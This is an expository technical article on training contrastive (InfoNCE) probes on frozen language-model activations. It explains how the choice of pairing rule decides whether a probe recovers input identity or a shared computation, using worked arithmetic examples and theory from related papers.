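# Contrastive probes on frozen language models: separating which input was read from what was computed

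## What a contrastive probe is and what it is asked to separate

A contrastive probe is a small map, usually a single matrix, that researchers train on a neural network's internal states to find out what those states have in common. For a language model, training pulls the states in chosen pairs together and pushes other states away, while the model itself stays unchanged. Depending on the pairs, the map may preserve what distinguishes one particular text, or something that many texts share, such as the fact that each asks for a sum. Researchers studying the operations inside a model need to tell these apart, because a map that only recognises texts can be mistaken for one that detects an operation.

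"Contrastive probe" can refer to more than one method. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) uses the term for linear maps that match a language model's states to an image model's features. Closely related experiments have other names, and some use nonlinear maps.

### Activations and ordinary probes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in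 small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer takes its input from the residual stream through one linear projection and adds its output through another. Two layers can therefore pass information along a few directions that other layers don't use, and what one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. This is a good reason to search for subspaces (sets of directions) with linear tools, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept has its own subspace.

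An ordinary probe is a second, much smaller model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) formalizes the procedure, which is to run the original model on a set of texts, store its activations at some layer, and train a classifier to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations alone. The original model stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the classifier learns. A linear probe consists of one vector w and scores an activation x by the product w·x; the version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages this score over the tokens of a text. If the probe works on new texts, the property is readable at that layer, but Belinkov stresses that the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the property for its own predictions.

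### The contrastive probe and its loss

An ordinary probe needs a label for every activation. A contrastive probe needs a pairing rule, which states which two activations count as partners. In its simplest form it is a matrix W with k rows and d columns, where d is the size of an activation and k is much smaller. It turns an activation x into a short vector:

z = Wx

Such a matrix has rank at most k, so its output depends on at most k independent directions of the activation. A similarity score s compares the short vectors. It is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

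The loss that most concerns us is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for training whole networks on speech, images and text. Take one activation as the anchor and call its projection zₐ. Its true partner, the positive, has the projection z₊. Mix the positive with N − 1 wrong candidates, the negatives, whose projections are the zⱼ. The loss for this anchor is then

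L = −log [ exp(s(zₐ, z₊)/τ) / ( exp(s(zₐ, z₊)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(zₐ, zⱼ)/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives and τ (tau) is a positive number known as the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the probe gives to the true partner. L is near zero when the probe picks the partner with confidence, and it equals log N when the probe cannot tell the candidates apart. Training averages L over many anchors and changes W so as to lower it.

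Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and three negatives have 0.5, 0.1 and 0. At τ = 0.5, the value Singh and colleagues used in their experiments, the positive gets a probability of 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. At τ = 0.07, the starting value of the adjustable temperature in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026), the probability is above 0.99, and nearly all of the small remaining loss comes from the negative at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the anchor. The original 2018 loss had no temperature and used a product of the two vectors with a learned matrix between them. *Stochastic Contrastive Learning* (2021) and much other later work use the cosine form with τ.

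Van den Oord and colleagues show that the ideal score for a candidate is proportional to its probability of being this anchor's partner divided by its probability as a random draw. A feature does not help the score if partners agree on it no more often than random pairs do, so the pairing rule determines which subspace the probe finds. They also show that log N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between anchor and partner, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, note that when the score is restricted, this bound generally stays loose even with infinitely many negatives. So when a contrastive probe fails, it shows only that a linear map of that size did not find the relation, which may still be present in some other form.

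The individual coordinates of z have no meaning on their own. Rotating all the short vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged, so the loss can determine a subspace and the relative weight of its directions, but no preferred axes within it.

In interpretability research, "contrastive" often refers to subtraction instead. The steering methods listed in *Contrastive Projection* (2026), including RepE, ActAdd and CAA, use matched pairs of inputs that differ in only one property. They subtract one input's activation from the other's to get a direction for that property. Subtraction therefore uses the difference between the two inputs, whereas a positive pair is used for what its members share, and it needs no set of wrong candidates.

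### Input identity and shared computation

Four arithmetic prompts are enough to define what a contrastive probe has to separate.

| | Numbers 47 and 25 | Numbers 38 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 47 + 25 = | 38 + 16 = |
| Comparison | Larger of 47 and 25: | Larger of 38 and 16: |

Input identity is the information in an activation that identifies the particular text, token or problem that produced it. In the table, it includes the two numbers. The test for it is whether the projection of "47 + 25 =" can be used to pick out the other prompt with 47 and 25 from many prompts with other numbers. Shared computation is an operation or intermediate role that different inputs have in common, here adding or comparing. The test for it is whether the projection of "47 + 25 =" is closer to that of "38 + 16 =" than to that of the comparison of 47 and 25. A subspace that holds only shared computation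 should pass the operation test and do no better than chance on the number test. If it does well on both, it also contains input identity, which is called leakage.

The same stored states can serve both purposes. *Prometheus Mind* (2026), a system that adds a memory to a frozen language model, trains two projections of the model's hidden states. The first is meant to capture word identity. It is trained to match the similarities between projected states to those between the words' input embeddings, which lowered the average similarity of distinct words from 0.981 to 0.094. The second is meant to capture the relation a question is about, so that "Where does my wife live?" should be close to "Where does my brother live?". The loss is a squared error on similarities rather than InfoNCE, but the two projections differ in their targets, much as contrastive probes differ in their pairing rules.

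Experimenters label inputs as having a "shared computation" based on the task, but the model may not divide its work the same way. It could recall 2 + 2 as a stored fact and compute 47 + 25 in several steps, though both are labeled addition. It could also use one mechanism for tasks with different labels, such as subtraction and comparison, if it compares two numbers by finding their difference. A probe that groups all additions has found something their activations have in common. This could be a procedure, a record that the prompt asked for a sum, or a trace of the plus sign.

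### Training and testing the probe

Training a probe starts with choosing a layer and a token position, and either choice can decide the outcome. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses matched pairs to compare prompts framed as tests with prompts framed as real use. In five models, the readout from the last token worked best in the middle to late layers. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it separated the two framings only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so for that model the study also reports an average over all the prompt's tokens. For the arithmetic prompts, the last token before the answer is a natural choice because the model has to predict the answer from there.

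The researcher then runs the frozen model over all the prompts once, stores the chosen activations, and centres them by subtracting the mean activation of the training set. Without centring, a component that all activations share can dominate the cosine similarity. Raw states may differ little in direction; in *Prometheus Mind*, distinct words had a similarity of 0.981. Some methods subtract a separate mean for each group of prompts. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses one mean for prompts that end in a positive answer word and another for prompts that end in a negative one. Subtracting a separate mean for each wording of the arithmetic prompts would remove the fixed trace of the wording, but if each wording belonged to only one operation, it would also remove much of the trace of the operation.

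To find shared computation, the researcher pairs two additions, or two comparisons, that have different numbers and preferably different wording. To find identity, the researcher pairs inputs that have the same numbers but differ in everything else. The easiest negatives to use are the other members of the same training batch, as in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues, 2020), which used batches of 3,072 word-and-image pairs. This works badly with only two operations, because about half of a random batch would share the anchor's operation and the loss would penalize the probe for detecting the match. The researcher can leave these false negatives out of the sum, or use a variant of InfoNCE with several positives for each anchor, as in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*.

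Gradient descent then lowers the loss by changing only W. The map can be larger than the simple form. Singh and colleagues train two matrices, one for text and one for images, that map into a shared space of 1,536 dimensions, so the matrices are not forced to have low rank. Ilharco and colleagues use a nonlinear probe, a small recurrent network followed by a linear layer, on frozen language models.

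The probe is tested on inputs that were not used in training. The common measure is retrieval accuracy, which is how often an anchor's true partner is the most similar of all N candidates. When there is a single partner, the chance rate is one in N. Changing only the numbers makes a weak test. If every addition in training contains a plus sign, W may have learned to detect plus signs, which would work just as well with new numbers. A harder test holds out whole templates, so that phrasings like "the total of 61 and 12" appear only after W is fixed. Ilharco and colleagues similarly trained on 1,400 object categories, tested on 200 others, and repeated this over five different splits.

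### Why identity is hard to remove

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, meaning with probability one over the random starting weights. This counts against the idea that a model discards the details of a prompt as it goes along, leaving only the operation in the later layers.

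The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, in which each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. It assumes that the vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for common activation functions such as GELU. The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

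The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token states of two fixed prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and random starting weights have probability zero of falling into a set with no volume. Gradient descent preserves this result because a step cannot map a region with volume into a set without any. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. The proof also does not cover quantisation, which rounds the weights.

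Tests on real models agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, using a threshold of 0.000001 for calling two states the same. They found no two the same in any model or layer, though states were sometimes close together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilt 20-token prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small without an error. The algorithm requires the states at every position, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last state to future work.

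A low-rank projection can still discard the input's identity, because the theorem covers the whole activation and W keeps only some of its directions. For example, suppose a model's activations have three coordinates. The first is +1 for adding or −1 for comparing, and the other two are the numbers in the prompt. The four prompts in the table then get four different activations, (1, 47, 25), (1, 38, 16), (−1, 47, 25) and (−1, 38, 16). The one-row matrix W = (1, 0, 0) sends both additions to 1 and both comparisons to −1, so no later calculation can recover the numbers from its output.

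Real activations are unlikely to be so tidy. A random matrix, even one with a single row, would almost never map two of finitely many distinct activations to exactly the same point, and a trained W will usually leave small differences too. Removal is therefore a matter of degree, which one can measure by testing whether a specified method, such as a linear classifier or a nearest-neighbour search, still recovers the numbers from z on new prompts. The directions for the operation and for the numbers may also overlap, so that removing one damages the other. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, expect such overlap between meaning and wording. They find a subspace by solving an eigenvalue problem rather than with InfoNCE, then split each activation into its component in that subspace and the complement, which is what remains after subtracting that component.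 Examining the complement is useful for any contrastive probe, because an operation that is still easy to read there is not confined to the subspace.

### Control tasks

If the activation identifies the input, a probe can succeed by recognising inputs and memorising what goes with each. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. To check for this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these tags. Only memorising the words helps with this control task. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. On states of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity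 of 26.0 points, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.2 points and raised its selectivity to 33.0, which is an argument for keeping W small too.

The natural control for a contrastive probe is to scramble the partners. Ilharco and colleagues matched words with images from a wrong category, the same wrong category each time. Using states from BERT, an early transformer, the probe ranked the correct image region in its top five for 36.0% of words with the real pairs and 0.4% with the scrambled pairs, which is about chance. Singh and colleagues retrain their probes on a language model with random weights. The injectivity theorem also holds for untrained models, so these states still identify their prompts, and a probe that does well on them is using information from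 the input rather than anything the model learned.

Belinkov finds that control tasks suit properties of single words but are harder to apply to whole sentences. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which conflicts with the paper's other evidence. The paper questions the method's assumption that a representation cannot encode a random labelling. The injectivity result strengthens that doubt, since a random tag tied to a word is a function of the word's identity. This matters less for a probe of shared computation, because the experimenter wants to know, among other things, how easily the probe can get at identity.

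Controls can also test for shortcuts other than identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

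## How the pairing rule decides what the probe finds

Four activations with two coordinates each are enough to show how the choice of partners changes the subspace that a contrastive probe finds.

### A worked example

Let the first coordinate be input identity, with the value 3 for the numbers 47 and 25 and −3 for 38 and 16. Let the second be the computation, with 1 for addition and −1 for comparison. The four arithmetic prompts then have the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Identity varies more than the computation, so a method that finds the direction of greatest variation would find identity.

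The anchor is (3, 1), the sum of 47 and 25. Scores are dot products and the temperature is 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the positive's term gives a form that is easier to compute by hand, where s₊ is the positive's score and the sⱼ are the negatives' scores:

L = log [ 1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − s₊) ]

If the rule pairs points that share an input but differ in operation, the positive is (3, −1) and the other two points are negatives. A probe that keeps only the identity axis gives the positive a score of 3 × 3 = 9 and each negative a score of 3 × (−3) = −9. The loss is log(1 + 2e⁻¹⁸), or about 0.00000003. A probe that keeps only the computation axis gives the positive a score of 1 × (−1) = −1 and the negatives scores of 1 and −1. Its loss is log(1 + e² + 1) = log 9.39 = 2.24, which is worse than the loss from guessing among three candidates, log 3 = 1.10.

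Now suppose the activations stay the same, but the positive is (−3, 1), which has the same operation and the other input. On the identity axis, the positive scores −9 and the negative (3, −1) scores 9, so the loss is log(2 + e¹⁸), or about 18. On the computation axis, the positive scores 1 and both negatives score −1, so the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻²), or about 0.24.

| Positive | Negatives | Identity only | Computation only | Both axes |
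|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1): same input | (−3, 1), (−3, −1) | 0.00 | 2.24 | 0.00 |
| (−3, 1): same operation | (3, −1), (−3, −1) | 18.00 | 0.24 | 16.00 |
| another (3, 1): same in both | (−3, 1), (−3, −1) | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| another (3, 1): same in both | (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

In the last two rows, the positive shares both properties with the anchor, as a rewording of the same sum might. Identity alone then brings the loss to about 0, so the probe doesn't need to use the operation. Adding (3, −1) to the candidates introduces a hard negative, a wrong candidate that shares a misleading property with the anchor, here its numbers. On the identity axis it scores 9, the same as the positive, so the loss rises to log 2 = 0.69. With both axes, the positive scores 10, the hard negative 8 and the others −8 and −10, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻² + e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻²⁰) = 0.13.

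A trained W can also stretch or shrink each axis. Let it multiply the identity coordinate by u and the computation coordinate by v, and write A = 9u² and B = v². The loss for same-operation pairs becomes

L = log(1 + e^(2A − 2B) + e^(−2B))

This rises with A and falls with B, so gradient descent shrinks the weight on identity and enlarges the weight on computation. For a positive that shares both properties, with the hard negative included, the loss splits into two parts:

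L = log(1 + e^(−2A)) + log(1 + e^(−2B))

Training now enlarges both weights. Without the hard negative, the loss is log(1 + e^(−2A) + e^(−2A − 2B)), and B has almost no effect on it once A is large.

The candidate (3, −1) also matters when the partners share only the operation. Without it, the loss for that rule is log(1 + e^(−2B)), which doesn't depend on A, so W can keep any identity information it picked up from its random starting values. Large random batches help somewhat, because differences in identity scatter the candidates' scores, and random scatter raises the loss on average. But the most direct way to penalise leakage is to include a candidate with the anchor's own numbers and a different operation.

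*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls the problem in the third row feature suppression. When several features could each solve the matching task, a network often uses the simplest, such as colour instead of shape, and ignores the rest. The paper argues that reducing the InfoNCE loss is not, in general, enough to prevent this.

Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, work out the general case for a finite set of items. Let c₁ be how often items i and j occur as a positive pair and c₂ how often they would occur together by chance. Setting the expected gradient to zero, they find that training moves the probability the model gives to j, with i as the anchor, towards

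c₁ / (c₁ + (n − 1)c₂)

where n is the number of candidates. For two items that are partners no more often than chance, c₁ = c₂ and the target is 1/n, the same as guessing. In a synthetic test with three categories, the measured values came close to the predicted ones (for one pair, 0.00115 against 0.00122). The formula treats each similarity as freely adjustable, which a small W does not allow, so for a probe it describes the target and not necessarily the result.

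### What the probe cannot see, and how low the loss can go

Some computations are common to every prompt in a data set. For example, all four arithmetic prompts require the model to read two numbers. Suppose this adds the same vector to every activation. Centring removes that vector because it is part of the mean. Even without centring, the vector would not help in the example, because giving every point a third coordinate of 5 raises each score by 25 and leaves the InfoNCE fraction unchanged. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) states the general principle that the best possible score is fixed only up to an arbitrary function of the anchor, since anything that adds equally to all candidates cancels. A probe trained only on additions therefore cannot find addition. To find a shared computation, the researcher has to include prompts that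 do not require it.

A probe can detect a computation that only some prompts share, but it can't bring the loss to zero with that computation alone. Suppose m candidates, counting the positive, share the anchor's computation. A probe that represents nothing else maps all m to the same point and gives them equal scores, so the positive's probability is at most 1/m and the loss is at least log m. In the last row of the table, two candidates are additions, and the computation axis alone gives a loss of 0.82. Stretching that axis would lower the loss towards log 2 ≈ 0.69, but never below it.

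With K equally frequent operations and N randomly drawn candidates, m is about 1 + (N − 1)/K. For 8 operations and 1,024 candidates, m is about 129 and the loss floor is log 129 = 4.86, compared with log 1,024 = 6.93 for guessing. A probe whose training loss flattens at 4.86 has learned everything about the operation that it can from the pairs, even though the curve may look like a failure. A loss that stays clearly below the floor on new prompts is more worrying, because it means that partners share something besides the operation, perhaps their wording, and that the probe is using it.

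The same numbers follow from the mutual-information bound. In the derivation by van den Oord and colleagues, r is the probability of a candidate given the anchor, divided by its probability as a random draw. With r as the score inside the fraction, the loss is the average of log[1 + (sum of r over the negatives)/r₊]. The average of r over random draws is 1, so the sum is about N − 1. For a probe that represents only the operation, r is K for a candidate that shares the anchor's operation and 0 for any other. Setting r₊ = K gives log(1 + (N − 1)/K), the earlier log m. Subtracting this from log N leaves slightly less than log K. The bound cannot exceed log K here, because two projections that hold only one of K equally likely operations share at most log K of information. For eight operations, log K is 2.08 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

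Input identity can contribute much more information than the operation. If there are 10,000 equally frequent inputs, partners with the same input share log 10,000 = 9.21 nats. The estimate cannot show all of this. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that log N minus the loss never exceeds log N, which is 6.93 here. That limit is still over three times what the operation can contribute, which explains why a probe will learn identity whenever the pairing rule lets partners share it. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) splits a version of the loss with two separately trained maps into minus twice the mutual information between the projections, plus two terms that cannot be negative. Lowering the loss therefore depends on keeping information that partners share, and the largest source of shared information can lower it the most.

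These bounds require the negatives to be independent random draws. Leaving out false negatives, as one would with only two operations, breaks that condition. The loss can then fall to nearly zero, and log N minus the loss may come out at 6 or 7 nats for a probe that holds only 2.08. Retrieval accuracy is still meaningful if one knows which candidates were in the set, but the loss no longer measures information. Deliberately choosing hard negatives also breaks the condition.

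### Two older methods that find the same subspace

For a linear probe on well-behaved data, InfoNCE comes close to two classical statistical methods. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions along which paired measurements correlate most. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions along which labelled groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

The link to CCA takes only a few steps. Bansal, Kavis and Sanghavi (2024), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models*, write the loss for many negatives, with dot-product scores, as

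L = −E[z · z₊] + E[ log E[exp(z · z̃)] ]

where E is an average and z̃ is the projection of a random activation. Take a W with a single row, so that z is one centred number, and suppose it has a Gaussian distribution with variance V. Let ρ be the correlation between the anchor's value and its partner's. The average in the first term is ρV. For a fixed z, the inner average in the second term is exp(Vz²/2), whose logarithm averages V²/2. The loss is therefore

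L = −ρV + V²/2

The probe can set V by scaling its row. If ρ is positive, the best choice is V = ρ, which gives a loss of −ρ²/2. If ρ is zero or negative, the best choice is V = 0, so the probe drops the direction. The result doesn't depend on the original size of the activation along that direction. With k rows, the best probe keeps the k uncorrelated directions with the highest positive correlations between partners, and these are CCA directions.

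The four activations aren't Gaussian, but their correlations agree with the table. Under the same-operation rule, ρ is −1 on the identity axis and 1 on the computation axis. Under the same-input rule, the signs are reversed. When partners share both properties, both correlations are 1. The probe can't use negative correlations because anchor and partner go through the same W. A probe with two separate matrices, like the one Singh and colleagues use for text and images, could use them by flipping the sign in one matrix. The fact that the partner always has the other numbers would then be a perfect clue to identity with only two inputs, but nearly useless with many.

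*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) proves a related result for image networks. If the representation is Gaussian and the batch grows without limit, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, a term that aligns partners plus a term that favours a white covariance, meaning uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. The formula above only favours whiteness, which CCA strictly requires, and weakly correlated directions end up with less variance.

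Suppose each operation produces a Gaussian cloud of activations, with the numbers and wording spreading the points around the operation's mean. Bansal and colleagues prove that if all the clouds have the same shape, linear InfoNCE finds the Fisher subspace, the one LDA would find from labels. It is the smallest subspace that preserves the probability of each operation given the activation, so projecting onto it loses no information about the operation. The proof allows for bad pairs, since both partners come from the same cloud only with probability δ, and otherwise the partner is drawn at random.

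Bad pairs do not change the subspace the probe finds, because they scale the correlation between partners by the same factor δ in every direction. Along a given direction, the correlation is δβ/(1 + β), where β is the variance between the clouds divided by the variance within them. A direction with β = 4 has a correlation of 0.8 for perfect pairs (δ = 1) and 0.4 if half the pairs are random (δ = 0.5), while a direction with β = 1/9 has 0.1 and 0.05. The directions keep the same order for any δ above zero, although the probe needs more data to find them when the correlations are weaker. In experiments on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, InfoNCE matched LDA on measures of clustering.

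A researcher who has labels for the operations can get the subspace directly from LDA. One reason to train a contrastive probe instead is that it needs only pairs, and a researcher may know that two prompts require the same procedure without having a list of all procedures. The LDA comparison also suggests how large W should be. After centring, K clouds of equal shape differ along at most K − 1 directions, so W needs at most seven rows for eight operations. Further rows can only pick up leakage or chance correlations in the training set.

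Neither method determines what each row represents, because rotating the projections leaves the loss unchanged. In the example, replacing the two coordinates with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, turns the anchor into (2.83, 1.41) and the hard negative into (1.41, 2.83). Their dot product is still 8 and the anchor's with itself is still 10, so the loss is still 0.13, but each coordinate now mixes identity with computation. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) finds the same ambiguity for nonlinear encoders. Even under ideal assumptions, a network trained with InfoNCE recovers the variables that generated its data only up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). Interpreting a single coordinate as "addition" therefore requires labels or some further constraint.

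### The content and style theorem

A linear probe on Gaussian clouds is a special case. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a much more general result for nonlinear encoders. They divide the hidden variables behind each observation into content c, which paired observations always share, and style s, which may differ between them. An encoder isolates content if its output is an invertible function of c alone. The output then contains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content implies.

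The theorem has these assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse produces the observation from c and s.
- The hidden variables are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- The partner has exactly the same content, and a random subset of its style variables changes.
- Every style variable has some chance of being in that subset. When it changes, its new values have a smooth density that is positive in a region around the old value.
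- The encoder is smooth, and its output has as many dimensions as there are content variables.

Content may influence style, so the two need not be independent. Under these conditions, an encoder isolates content if it minimises the squared distance between its outputs for paired inputs, minus the entropy of its outputs. Entropy here measures how evenly the outputs fill the available space.

The proof begins with an encoder that reaches the minimum. It takes only the content and spreads it uniformly over the unit cube, so partners get identical outputs and the entropy is as high as it can be. Any other minimiser must also have zero distance between partners and maximum entropy. If its output depended on style anywhere, some partners would get different outputs with positive probability, because style can vary in every direction around its current value, and the distance would not be zero.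 So the output depends on content alone. The last step uses the uniform distribution to show that the map from content to output is invertible. InfoNCE approximates this objective because, as the number of negatives grows without limit, its numerator acts as the distance term and its denominator as an estimate of entropy.

In this theorem, "content" means whatever the pairs leave unchanged, so a plus sign that appears in every addition counts as content. The theorem supports a contrastive search for shared computation only if the pairs vary everything else, including the wording, position and length of the prompt.

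In an experiment with computer-generated images, changing what the paired copies had in common reversed what the encoder learned. To test this, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered objects of seven classes with known positions, rotations and colours, and trained encoders on differently altered copies of each picture. When the copies differed only by small crops, the encoder's output predicted the background hue perfectly (R² = 1.00, where R² is the share of variance explained), while a linear classifier identified the object's class 14% of the time, which is chance. When they added colour distortion to the crops, class accuracy rose to 100% and the R² for background hue fell to 0.02.

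They also tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content and five style variables. Content was recoverable in every setting, with an R² of at least 0.98. Style had an R² of 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. Some of the 0.80 is unavoidable, because content then partly predicts style. In the same way, if the additions in a data set tend to have larger numbers than the comparisons, even a perfect operation subspace will predict the size of the numbers. In a third setting, the variables were correlated within each block but the blocks were independent of each other, and style still had an R² of 0.37. Content could not predict style in that setting, so the trained encoder must have kept some information about style.

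A probe on a frozen language model meets only some of the theorem's assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different activations, which fits the requirement of invertibility. But operations and words are discrete, and the theorem assumes continuous variables, though its authors believe the result holds more broadly. Requiring W to be linear is also a severe restriction, because the theorem describes the best of all smooth encoders. The best linear map may be unable to isolate the operation even when a nonlinear one could.

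### Where practice departs from the theory

In the theorem, a hidden variable is either fixed or free to change. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) object in *InfoNCE* that in practice all the variables change between partners, some a little and others a lot. Earlier results that recover every variable assume that all of them change to the same extent. To study the cases in between, Rusak and colleagues gave each variable its own concentration, a number that is high if the variable's values in the two partners are close and low if they are far apart.

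In synthetic data with ten variables, five of which had a lower concentration and so varied more, standard InfoNCE lost those five almost completely, with an R² near 0. A modified loss, AnInfoNCE, learns a weight for each dimension and recovered all ten. On generated images of handwritten digits, with ten different concentrations between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE recovered 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE. On real photographs, AnInfoNCE retained more information but made object classification less accurate. For CIFAR10, the average accuracy at identifying which alterations an image had undergone rose from 57.7% to 80.5%, while classification accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On the much larger ImageNet, classification accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

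Losing information that varies strongly between partners helps remove input identity, but it may also remove parts of the computation. If both partners are additions but only one needs a carry, the probe may discard information about carrying along with the numbers, even though carrying is part of addition.

Rusak and colleagues' analysis also covers hard negatives, which tend to resemble the anchor. They show that a variable's usefulness then depends on the positives' concentration minus the negatives'. If both agree with the anchor equally closely on a variable, the difference is zero and the variable doesn't help find the partner. The effect of (3, −1) in the example was one case of this. If every negative shared the anchor's input, input identity would cancel completely, even if the positive shared that input too.

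A subspace can contain the right information and still misrepresent distances. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that contrastive learning preserves the distances between hidden variables only if an anchor's partners can come from anywhere in the hidden space that the data occupy, if only rarely. When some variables stay fixed across each pair, a map that distorts distances can reach a strictly lower loss than any map that preserves them. Same-operation pairs keep the operation fixed, so an addition is never paired with a comparison. It is therefore risky to infer a hierarchy of operations from such a subspace, for instance to conclude that a model treats subtraction as more like comparison than like addition because the projections of subtraction lie closer to those of comparison. The paper also proposes a corrected loss under which a distance-preserving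 map can be optimal, but distorted maps may be optimal too, and which one is learned then depends on the limits of the encoder.

Limiting the encoder can also help a probe group prompts that were never paired. Suppose we want all additions to end up together, but we pair each prompt only with a reworded version of itself, so nothing in the pairs links one sum to another. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, prove that InfoNCE can still recover such groups, with any finite number of negatives, if the encoder is too simple to split a group without also separating some item from its own altered copy. No such guarantee is possible for an arbitrarily powerful encoder. Their encoders output only yes-or-no values and their examples are images, so the proof does not apply directly to W, but it does give a reason to prefer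 simple probes that is separate from Hewitt and Liang's concern about memorising.

### Learning several subspaces at once

One can train a separate subspace for each property instead of relying on one probe to discard everything else. Cox and Barker (2026) did this for speaker and content in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*. Despite the term "post-training" in the title, the speech model stays frozen. They average its last-layer states over each recording and train a small nonlinear network on the averages. The network has 768 outputs, 384 for the speaker and 384 for the content.

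A speech synthesiser read the same 256 texts in each of 32 voices, producing 8,192 recordings. Each training batch crosses 16 voices with 32 texts, so an anchor has 31 positives for the speaker subspace (the same voice with other texts) and 15 for the content subspace (other voices with the same text). Every positive for one subspace is a hard negative for the other, which is the kind of candidate the arithmetic example needed. Each subspace has its own contrastive loss, a variant of InfoNCE that spreads the target probability evenly over all the positives. A further penalty, the sum of the squared entries of Z₁ᵀZ₂, discourages overlap, where Z₁ and Z₂ hold the two sets of projections for the batch, with one recording per row.

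The results for WavLM, one of three speech models tested, show a partial separation. On a task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, the error rate was 38.7% with the original averaged states, 24.7% with the speaker subspace and 42.5% with the content subspace (chance is 50%). The separation was weaker for keyword recognition, where a classifier scored 96.9% on the original states and 93.0% on the content subspace, but still 84.9% on the speaker subspace. Cox and Barker suggest that keywords may need little content information, or that a substantial amount has leaked. Leakage seems the better explanation, because the classifier scored only 81.5% on a speaker subspace trained alone, without the penalty. Training the two subspaces together also brought no gain on the matching tasks.

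The form of the penalty may help to explain this. It is small when the coordinates of one subspace are uncorrelated with those of the other over a batch, so the speaker subspace can still hold facts about words that the content subspace doesn't represent. For linear probes, making the rows of W₁ and W₂ perpendicular does not guarantee that their outputs are uncorrelated. The covariance between the outputs is W₁ΣW₂ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, so perpendicular subspaces can carry the same information if the activations are correlated across them.

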